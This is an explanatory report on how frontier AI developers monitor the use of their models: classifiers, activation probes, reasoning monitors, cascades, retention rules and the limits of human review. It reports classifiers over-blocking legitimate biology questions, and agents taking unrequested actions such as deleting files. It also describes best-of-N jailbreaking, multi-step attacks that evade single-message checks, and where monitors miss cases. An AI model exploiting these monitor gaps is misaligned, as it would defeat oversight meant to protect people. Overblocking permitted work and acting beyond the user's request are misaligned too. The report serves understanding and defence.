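# How frontier AI developers use AI to monitor the use of their models

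## What usage monitoring is and what a developer can see

In usage monitoring, a company that runs an AI model examines what its customers do with the model, to find and stop uses that break the company's rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, both do this. Other AI models do most of the examining. They can go through far more conversations than any staff could read, and they flag the ones that look suspect. People then review some of the flagged conversations. The share they review, and what they do with it, varies by company, product and kind of harm.

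Developers monitor production usage, which is what customers do with a released model, as opposed to the tests that the developer runs. The smallest unit is an interaction, which consists of one prompt and the model's response. A series of interactions is called a conversation, or an agent session if the model acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each conversation or session belongs to an account, which may represent one person or a company whose product passes on requests from thousands of people the developer has no dealings with.

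Requests arrive by three main routes. Consumers use an app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. Software companies connect their own programs through an application programming interface (API). Others rent the same models from a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. In that case, the reseller may hold the records.

The basic tool is the classifier, a program that gives a text a score or a label, such as "likely weapons request". Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or extra training. Several can run at once, each looking for one type of violation. When a classifier finds a possible violation, the system adds a flag, an automated mark on the interaction or account. A false positive is a flag on a harmless case, and a false negative is a harmful case that isn't flagged.

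Two ratios measure these errors. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. When harm is rare, a classifier can have high recall but low precision. Suppose that 100 messages in a million are harmful, and that a classifier flags 90 of them along with one in every thousand harmless messages. Its recall is 90 percent, but it has also flagged about 1,000 harmless messages, so its precision is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8 percent. A person reviewing the flags would read about eleven harmless messages for every harmful one.

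Developers decide what their classifiers flag, and sometimes they deliberately flag harmless use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every question about biology, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that the annoyance to honest users was bearable. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's list of rules, retrained it, and cut these blocks by about 85 percent in its own testing. The number of false positives therefore depends on both the quality of the technology and how cautious the company wanted to be at the time.

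Real-time monitoring runs while the model answers and can stop or change the answer. Offline monitoring analyzes stored usage after the answer has been sent, so it can't block that answer, but it can cover weeks of traffic at once. Either kind can lead to enforcement, which means warning, restricting, suspending or banning an account.

### Why developers monitor at all

Tests before release cover only the misuse that testers think of, and they cannot identify which customers will later misuse the product. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its staff found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Anthropic says it therefore built new detection methods before the launch, along with a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

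Some harm also doesn't show up in any single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5 percent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 400 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87 percent. A check on one message at a time would record nearly all of these attempts as refusals, so the safeguards would appear to be working. Only a person or program that can see all 400 attempts together could recognize the attack.

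OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, also describes how a user can carry out a cyberattack through steps that OpenAI would permit individually, spread over several sessions, accounts and tools. Stolen passwords pose a related problem. A thief who takes over a bank's account with an AI developer may send requests that would look ordinary from another customer but reveal the theft because they differ from the account's past behavior. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists this kind of theft among the misuse the company has seen.

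These arguments for storing customers' text come from the companies themselves. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found such storage hard to accept, and some had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or outputs. The calculation about repeated attempts holds whether or not one trusts Anthropic, though. The customers mostly dispute who should hold the text and who may read it.

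### Training, testing and usage research

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides the company's safety work into four stages: pre-training, in which a model learns patterns from data; post-training, which shapes how it uses those patterns; evaluation before release; and monitoring after release. Monitoring is easy to confuse with the earlier stages, partly because any of the four can result in a user not getting an answer.

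Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, with no outside program involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts were deliberately hard, so we can infer little from the figure about ordinary traffic. A second layer, such as a classifier, can catch attacks that the model fails to refuse. If a classifier missed one in ten of the remaining 8.5 percent, fewer than 1 percent of the attacks would get past both.

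That calculation only works if the classifier does about as well on prompts that got past the model as on any others. It may not, because a prompt that gets past one language model may well get past another. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make their failures less correlated, but it doesn't publish a figure for how well this works.

A refusal also does not affect the user's account, so the user can rephrase the request and try again. Monitoring can connect these attempts and lead to a ban. It can also change what the model refuses. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it switches on a stricter setting that it has trained into Astra, and the model then refuses a broader range of requests about cybersecurity.

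In testing before release, the developer chooses the prompts and knows what a good answer would be. Some of the prompts come from earlier monitoring. OpenAI, for example, builds one of its main test sets from difficult conversations in production data. Because OpenAI picks these conversations for their difficulty, the error rates on them do not show how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use. To estimate how common a harm is, a developer has to look at production usage, and even there it counts only the cases it detects.

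Research into what people use AI for is the hardest of the three to separate from monitoring, because it uses the same tools. Anthropic uses systems such as Clio, which summarizes conversations and clusters them by topic, and has drawn on such work to study the emotional effects of using Claude. It lists this research under monitoring because the findings can inform its safeguards. The practical difference is that a usage study produces a count or a chart and does not lead to anyone losing their account.

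### The path of a message

A student might ask ChatGPT, running on GPT-6 Astra, why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI says it restricts this kind of help for ordinary users, since the same advice could help someone make a weapon.

If the student attaches a picture, software checks it for child sexual abuse material. This check overrides most privacy promises. On the API, OpenAI keeps a suspect image for manual review even if the customer has a zero-retention contract.

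The question then goes to the model, which may refuse it because of its training. A separate two-tier system runs around the model. First, a fast classifier checks whether each message concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. A request for a soup recipe is not checked further, but the student's question goes on to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model determines where the response falls in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it counts as high-risk.

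For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces each piece of text. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing on the screen while another check examines the content itself and either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

Anthropic's systems can also steer an answer instead of blocking it, by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude receives before the user's words. On Fable 5, a biology question that triggers the classifier goes to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, which answers instead. The systems take all of these steps without waiting for an employee.

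A separate monitor checks agents for misalignment, which here means conduct that departs from what the user asked for, such as deleting files that nobody wanted deleted. It reviews the agent's written reasoning and actions, and it can pause or end the session. It runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, an action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the session does not undo it. The line between real-time and offline monitoring is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest. A flag doesn't establish that the user broke a rule or that the agent did anything wrong. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may get to judge the flag instead of OpenAI staff, by reviewing the agent's actions and deciding whether it should continue.

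Developers also store data after the model responds. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. For consumer accounts, Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. So for as long as five years, Anthropic may have a record that a classifier flagged a user's chat but no longer have the chat itself, which would be needed to check whether the flag was justified.

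When customers use a model through a cloud reseller, its developer may never see the text. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stores the traffic itself and does not share it with the model's developer. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS retains all traffic for up to 30 days by default, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's proprietary models, it retains only the flagged traffic. This protects privacy better, but it discards the harmless-looking messages that would make up most of an attack built from permitted steps.

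Offline monitoring examines stored data. Models can summarize each of an account's interactions and then summarize those summaries (hierarchical summarization), or group conversations across many accounts. Analysts compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with normal use. They also follow social media and hacker forums for signs of abuse that the classifiers missed.

Policy staff write the usage rules, which determine what the classifiers look for, but they will probably never see the student's question. Enforcement staff apply the rules to accounts. Threat-intelligence staff investigate who is behind the most serious misuse, how they work and how to stop them. At Anthropic, all of them belong to one Safeguards team, together with engineers and data scientists. What investigators find can also improve the automated monitoring. OpenAI tests its monitors partly on conversations that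 its investigations team has supplied, to make sure the monitors catch them.

An employee would read the student's question only if it were flagged first, and the companies' descriptions of what happens after a flag are vaguer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation, which can lead to a ban. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which the company updated six days later, says only that its team "may review flagged content". These accounts can both be true, since the earlier text is mainly about violence and the later one covers everything. They leave unclear how many flags no person opens and whether software alone can restrict an account.

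Anthropic is more specific about who can read stored conversations. Organizations that had zero data retention must now let Anthropic store their conversations if they want to use its most capable models. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as a conversation being flagged, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. The rules do not require anyone to read a flagged conversation.

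## The volume of use compared with what people can review

There is far too much text for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to read all of it. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. In February, OpenAI had announced 900 million weekly users.

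The only official count of ChatGPT messages is more than 2.5 billion a day. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's collection of figures, describes this as the latest number OpenAI has disclosed, and Elfsight, another vendor, dates it to the middle of 2025. ChatGPT has gained at least 300 million weekly users since February 2026 alone, so the current number is probably a good deal higher.

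Google reports the traffic through its API in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) put that traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, more than four times the 7 billion that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a year earlier in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). These figures exclude the Gemini app, which has over a billion monthly users.

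*Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it was in the same months of 2025. Revenue is a poor substitute for a count of messages, because prices differ between models and change over time, but it probably could not have grown that much without a very large increase in use.

### How many people do the reviewing

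Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many people review its users' conversations. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains that Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires "very large" platforms and search engines to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications and training. OpenAI published its report for 2025 under Articles 15 and 24 instead. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company uses both automated tools and people, but doesn't give the number of people.

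The available evidence about staffing is indirect. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a newspaper column, estimated that everyone working on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred people. Olson called the estimate rough, and it covers safety work in general, much of which doesn't involve reading users' conversations. It may also leave out contractors, who may do some of the reviewing at OpenAI. *User safety and risk operations analyst*, an OpenAI advertisement for a job in Dublin, describes setting up processes for labeling, content moderation, user reports and appeals, partly in cooperation with "Vendor teams".

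Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI handles user reports. They posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT answers through the company's form for EU users. OpenAI responded to only one of the twenty reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. This gives no sign that the team handling reports has time to spare, but staff may have read the others without replying, and twenty reports from one account make a small test.

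Social media companies have published more about their human reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in the early 2020s that it had about 15,000 people reviewing content. *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a comparison by INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, found that Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube all list their human moderators by language and have very few for the smaller languages.

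Even these workforces never read everything on their platforms. They also get help that an AI developer mostly lacks, because some of the people who see a public post will report it. Usually only the user sees a conversation with ChatGPT, and a user who wants help with a crime will not report the answer, so the developer has to find the case itself.

### How long the reading would take

Suppose that OpenAI wanted a person to read every interaction in ChatGPT, at mid-2025 volumes. Assume that the reviewer takes 30 seconds to read a prompt and its response, reads for six hours (360 minutes) in a working day, and works five days out of seven. OpenAI would then need

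2.5 billion × 0.5 minutes ÷ 360 minutes × 7/5 ≈ 4.9 million reviewers.

That is more than 300 times the workforce Meta reported, not counting supervisors or cover for holidays and sick leave. The 30 seconds is a guess, and long answers would take longer to review. Even at five seconds per interaction, which is too short to judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous, the company would need about 800,000 people. At 30 seconds each, a staff of 15,000 would get through about 7.7 million interactions a day, or one in every 320.

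Google's API traffic of 32 billion tokens a minute makes the mismatch look even worse. A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 333 tokens a minute, so reading all of that traffic would take 96 million people at any one time. This overstates the task, since programs often resend the whole conversation with each request, and a reviewer could skip the repeated text. If nine-tenths of the tokens were repeats, Google would still need nearly ten million people reading at any one time, and several times as many employees to cover all the shifts.

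Agents add a different difficulty because a single interaction can be very long. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic monitored Claude's use of computers and reports that one interaction can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and images. A reviewer would need ten hours to read an interaction of 200,000 tokens, compared with 30 seconds for an ordinary chat message. If one interaction in a thousand were that long, the total reading time would more than double.

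Reading speed may also be the wrong measure for an agent's record, which consists largely of commands, program output and screenshots. A reviewer can skim most of it, but the harmful step may be one line among thousands, and the reviewer may need to know the software to recognize it. Sumers and colleagues use a model to summarize each interaction in a few hundred tokens, which a person can read in about a minute. The reviewer then depends on the model to have included any harmful step in the summary.

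### The argument for AI review

From figures like these, one can build an argument that AI review is unavoidable. It has three premises:

- The volume of use exceeds what people can read.
- Serious misuse is rare, so a developer has to examine nearly all of the traffic to find it.
- Simple tools, such as lists of forbidden words, cannot judge what a text means.

If all three hold, the developer needs something that can read and understand nearly everything, and at present only an AI model can do that. Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic have made parts of this case. They write that having people review the traffic that classifiers did not flag "is impractical due to the scale of modern AI deployments" and could intrude on users' privacy. The privacy objection would remain even if labor were free, because nearly all of the users whose conversations were read would have done nothing wrong.

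#### Hiring more people

AI developers are rich and could certainly hire more than a few hundred reviewers, but no company could hire 4.9 million. Google's traffic quadrupled in a year, so a developer that recruited enough reviewers would almost immediately need many more. If the largest social networks have few moderators for smaller languages, an AI developer would probably face the same shortage.

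Human review also tends to be slower. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of moderation on very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, found that automation was correlated with faster enforcement and manual moderation with longer delays, though this may be because platforms give people the harder cases. The study also found that manual moderation was more specific to particular countries, which could be an advantage where national laws differ. So there are good reasons to hire more people for the cases that need judgment, but hiring falls short by a factor of hundreds if the goal is to read everything.

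#### How rare serious misuse is

It is hard to establish how rare misuse is, because developers know only about the misuse they detect. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a rough indication. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual abuse. If ChatGPT's users sent 2.5 billion messages a day, they sent about 450 billion in that time, or about 3.6 million for every report.

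That ratio may be far from the true rate. One report can concern many messages, and a company that missed most of the abuse would also publish a low number. Other kinds of misuse, such as spam, are surely more common. The premise depends on the gravest kinds being rare, such as a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. Missing even a handful of those cases could matter a great deal, whereas a developer might accept missing half of the spam.

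#### What a random sample can find

A developer could have its staff read a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. For some purposes this works very well. Suppose that reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no violation of a certain kind. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The reviewers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n* after *n* draws without a violation.

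At two minutes per conversation, 3,000 conversations take 100 hours to read, so 17 people could read a new sample every day in about six hours each. A larger service doesn't need a larger sample, as long as the sample is truly random and the reviewers recognize violations.

A sample of that size has only a 0.03 percent chance (3,000 in ten million) of containing a case that occurs once in ten million conversations. If the average conversation contains five of the user's messages, ChatGPT handles 500 million conversations a day, and about 50 of them would be such cases. Reviewers who read 3,000 random conversations a day would find one about every nine years and miss more than 160,000 others in that time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, they would have to read about 30 million conversations, which would take a million hours at two minutes each.

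Using AI to review a random sample makes a larger sample practical, but even a large sample can miss rare cases. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes using the system of that name to analyze a million randomly chosen conversations. A sample of that size has only about a 10 percent chance of including a case that occurs once in ten million conversations. In general, the share of cases a random sample catches equals the share of traffic it covers, so a developer that wants to catch 90 percent of cases has to examine 90 percent of its traffic.

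Reviewers can find many more cases if a classifier first selects the conversations they read. Suppose it screens every conversation and flags the most suspicious 0.1 percent, which contain 90 percent of the cases. About one in 11,000 flagged conversations would then be a real case. By reading the same 3,000 conversations a day, reviewers would find one roughly every four days instead of every nine years. They would read no more than before because the classifier would have screened out the other 99.9 percent.

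Random samples are still the best way to check that program. By reading conversations that the classifier did not flag, staff can estimate how much it misses without relying on another model. But finding no violations in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations is still compatible with a miss rate just under 1 in 1,000, which at 500 million conversations a day would mean nearly 500,000 missed cases. Developers can therefore use random samples to measure how well they detect common violations, but they learn very little about the rarest ones this way.

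#### What simple tools can do

Keyword lists are fast, cheap to run and easy to inspect. They fail because people use the same words for very different purposes. Anthropic found that its trained classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted résumé advice, because their résumés contained personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat statistics. A list of violent words would presumably flag many more of the players. The classifiers also missed some harmful requests for Claude to translate text, and an English word list would have nothing to match in text written in another language.

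Some misuse involves no suspicious words. Sumers and colleagues describe a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and only the wider pattern of use distinguishes the two. Their monitoring model also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its written instructions had not specifically covered them. A keyword list can't catch cases like these, because someone has to think of each entry in advance.

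Some monitoring doesn't require an AI model. Simple software can recognize an exact copy of a known abuse image without interpreting what the picture shows. Counting prompts is enough to spot an account that sends 400 near-identical ones in an hour. These tools reduce the work left for AI models, but they can't replace the models where the harm depends on what somebody means.

#### Verifying customers

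An AI developer could check who its customers are, as banks do before opening an account, and then put less effort into reading what trusted customers write. This seems feasible for large businesses. According to Rijo's report on the filing, more than 11,900 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. If 100 staff each checked one customer per working day, they would finish in about six months.

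ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. About 100 million of them pay and have therefore given OpenAI some payment details, but the other 1.1 billion or so have not. Software could check their identity documents, but many users would resent the loss of privacy, and people without suitable documents would lose access.

Knowing a customer's verified name also gives a developer little idea of what they will do next. A thief can steal a trusted company's password, as section 1 described, and a company with an honest record may pass on requests from customers whom nobody has verified. Verification does make a ban harder to evade, because the banned user cannot simply open another account under a false name. It also lets a developer reserve its riskiest features for people it knows something about. Verification is therefore a good complement to reading, but it could replace reading only if verified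 customers never misused the product.

#### Limiting deployment

The volume of 2.5 billion messages a day is the result of business decisions, though the premise about volume treats it as a given. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's Adam Fry, reports that ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months. OpenAI could have grown more slowly. With a staff of 15,000, a developer that insisted on human reading could offer a chat service of about 7.7 million interactions a day and have people read all of them.

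Hardly anyone proposes shrinking a general chatbot by a factor of 320, and most of its users would lose something valuable for no gain in safety. A company that did it alone might also lose users to a competitor. A developer could more plausibly keep the general product open to everyone and restrict only the functions that could do the most harm, either to a small group of users or to a volume that its staff can follow. Anthropic's early block on biology questions in Claude Fable 5 went some way in this direction, though it applied by subject and wasn't based on how much its reviewers could read.

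This objection shows that AI review is unavoidable only because a company has decided to serve a billion people with a model that can help with almost anything. Someone who thinks nobody should run such a service without human review can accept every number in this section and conclude that the service should be smaller.

### From reading to deciding

With services as large as today's, AI models must do most of the reading. The volume of use doesn't require them to also decide what happens to the user, because the number of decisions depends on how many conversations the classifiers flag, which developers can adjust.

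Suppose that the classifiers flag one interaction in 1,000 and that a person spends two minutes on each flag. At 2.5 billion interactions a day, OpenAI would need about 19,000 reviewers, somewhat more than Meta reported. If the classifiers flag one in 100,000, fewer than 200 people could review every flag. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish their overall flag rates, so outsiders cannot tell which rate is closer to theirs. If a company sets its classifiers to flag only the most blatant cases, its reviewers will keep up easily but see very little of the misuse.

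A developer can also have a model do the reading and leave the decisions to people. When Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024, it said it did not use Clio's results for automated enforcement, partly because of the risk of false positives. People might be able to review every ban, too. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. About 1,300 people, reading full time, could have spent five minutes on each. That would be a large department, but a possible one for a company with $16.3 billion in revenue over the same six months.

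## Flagging single messages with classifiers and reasoning models

Every automated check uses computing time, which adds up when a developer handles billions of messages a day. The developer therefore runs the checks that need the least computing on every message and keeps the more demanding ones for messages that already look suspicious. OpenAI names hash-matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models among its tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also added probes, which use the numbers inside a model as it works.

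### Hashes and blocklists

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the same file always gives the same code. To find known images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic computes the hash of each picture that users upload to its own products and checks it against databases of such images. A match is strong evidence, but the method misses new pictures because they aren't in any database. A classifier can also score new pictures, and OpenAI (2026) has published documentation for one such classifier. Blocklists check text for known entries, such as web addresses or fixed phrases, and have the same weakness as keyword lists.

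### Probes

A probe is a very small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. In the simplest kind, the developer trains one weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · x + b), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s).

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A score above the developer's chosen threshold counts as a flag.

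The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

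The newest published figures come from Reflection AI, which offers a model called Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect people using Beam for hacking. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for one token can depend on earlier messages. To test it, they split recorded agent sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and tried two thresholds.

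At the looser threshold, the probe flagged 93.1 percent of the harmful passages and raised at least one flag in 5.44 percent of the harmless sessions. At the stricter threshold, those figures fell to 65.0 percent and 0.98 percent. Many of the harmless sessions in this test were hard to tell from misuse. At the looser threshold, the probe flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

With 64 people using Beam at once, the probe reduced the amount of text the model produced per second by 0.6 percent when it had its own graphics chip, in addition to the four running the model. When the probe shared one of those four, the reduction was 4.8 percent. The probe needs little computation, and even the larger reduction is small, but achieving the smaller one took 25 percent more chips.

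To stop a harmful answer, the probe must also flag it in time. In 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions, the probe raised its first flag only after the first harmful passage, and in another 168 it never raised one.

Alfano and colleagues had a language model label the passages as harmful or not, and left out those on which it reached no clear result. The recall of 93.1 percent therefore measures agreement with another AI model on the clearer cases. When the researchers manually reviewed flags within harmful sessions that had been counted as false, many of the passages did appear harmful, so some of the errors were probably in the labels.

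### Classifiers trained on written rules

A small language model trained for a single task takes more compute than a probe, because it has to process the text again from the beginning. Anthropic calls its main examples constitutional classifiers. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how they are made. Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. For instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic then generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains the classifier on them.

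The people who write the constitution shape millions of the classifier's later decisions without seeing any of the messages. When they edit the constitution, even to correct a mistake, Anthropic has to retrain the classifier before the change takes effect, as it did with the biology rules for Fable 5.

The first version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. An answer can look harmless without the question, so Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that checks both together. It checks the answer in small batches as Claude produces it and can stop the response partway through.

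### Language models that reason about a policy

A general language model needs no special training to act as a monitor. The developer puts the written policy and the message into its prompt and asks for a judgment. OpenAI's safety reasoner, which compares answers with a taxonomy of threats, is one such monitor. Policy staff can change what the monitor looks for by rewriting the policy. The monitor can also explain its judgment so that a reviewer can check it, though the explanation may not match how the model arrived at the judgment.

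These monitors are expensive. Checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI said that some new safety monitoring required about 20 percent extra computing, as reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI gave that figure while pausing some of its training, so it may be a poor guide to the computing needed to check customers' messages.

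A more expensive monitor isn't always more accurate. At the looser threshold, Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general language model, caught 72.7 percent. But the probe had been trained for this task, and it lost its lead when Alfano and colleagues tested single requests instead of long sessions. At the stricter threshold, the probe caught 67.6 percent of the harmful requests and flagged 2.00 percent of the harmless ones. Another language model, GLM-5.3 Flash, caught 62.2 percent and flagged only 0.27 percent. Because harmful requests are so rare, most developers would probably give up those five points of recall to avoid six-sevenths of the false alarms.

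Google DeepMind compared its own probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap language model, on prompts about cyberattacks. The probe that the researchers selected and Flash each missed 8.6 percent of short attack prompts. The probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts, compared with 0.3 percent for Flash. It flagged fewer legitimate security questions than Flash (6.7 percent compared with 14.1 percent) but missed more attacks that develop over several turns (26 percent compared with 14 percent). The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

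Those results depend partly on how Kramár and colleagues weighted errors when setting the thresholds. They gave a false flag on ordinary use a weight of 50, a missed attack 5 and a false flag on a legitimate security question 2. They counted a false flag on ordinary use as ten times worse than a missed attack because, they argue, real attacks are rare. Someone more worried about attacks could use the same probe with different weights and get fewer misses but more false flags.

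### Combining cheap and expensive checks

Many false positives are acceptable in a first classifier that only passes flagged messages to a second one, because users don't notice when the first wrongly flags their messages. Anthropic compares passing on a message to escalating a request to a manager.

Cunningham and colleagues built such a system in two steps. In the first, a small classifier examined every exchange and sent about 10 percent to a second classifier that cost three times as much to run. If the second classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

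1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The first check uses about 77 percent of that compute because it has to process everything. In the second step, the researchers replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and sent about 5.5 percent of traffic on to the next check. Average compute fell to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of its previous level.

The second check combines the probe's score with the classifier's, weighting them 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because a probe and a classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two classifiers that both read the text.

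The researchers tried four designs, listed newest first. To test them, they paid people to look for serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Real queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
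| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |

Anthropic estimates that the newest design adds about 1 percent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, while *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reported an overhead of 23.7 percent.

The other two columns are less clear. The newest design's rate of 5.1 comes from a single weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and the 8.9 in the third row comes from two weaknesses, so chance could easily explain the difference. None of these figures is recall in the ordinary sense, which would be the share of harmful requests that the system caught. Nobody can calculate that share for real users, because nobody knows how many harmful requests they sent in the same period.

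Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent with the first version to 0.05 percent with the newest. The older figure represents only 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer one comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it counts every refusal, so the true rate of false positives may be slightly lower. In the comparison above, the oldest design refused 0.073 percent of queries, so the improvement was only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the newest one.

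The first stage of OpenAI's biology monitor instead sorts messages by topic. It would send all of a biology student's questions to the second stage, however innocent, whereas Anthropic's probe would pass on only the suspicious ones. Sorting by topic therefore requires more second-stage checks, but recognizing that a text concerns viruses is easier than recognizing a bad purpose.

Google DeepMind tested a third arrangement, in which a language model checks only the messages whose probe scores fall in an uncertain middle range. The system passes messages with very low scores and treats those with very high scores as attacks. When the researchers sent about 8 percent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since added probes to the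 public versions of Gemini.

OpenAI goes further in monitoring the agents it runs inside the company. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that a case passes through before a person responds: activation probes, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

### Why most flags are still wrong

Suppose a service handles a billion messages, 1,000 of them harmful. A first check with 95 percent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent flags 950 of the harmful messages and about a million harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is correct. A second check then keeps 95 percent of the flagged harmful messages and removes 99 percent of the harmless ones. This leaves about 10,900 flagged messages, of which about 900 are harmful.

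The second check makes human review feasible. At two minutes per flag and six hours of reading a day, it would take more than 5,500 people to review the million flags in one day, but about 60 to review the 10,900. Eleven out of twelve of those remaining flags would still be harmless, and the reviewers would never see the hundred or so harmful messages that one of the two checks had missed.

When precision is this low, it is hard to tell whether the reviewers are doing their job, because a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 92 percent of the time. The company would have to measure how many of the harmful cases its reviewers recognize, for example by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows.

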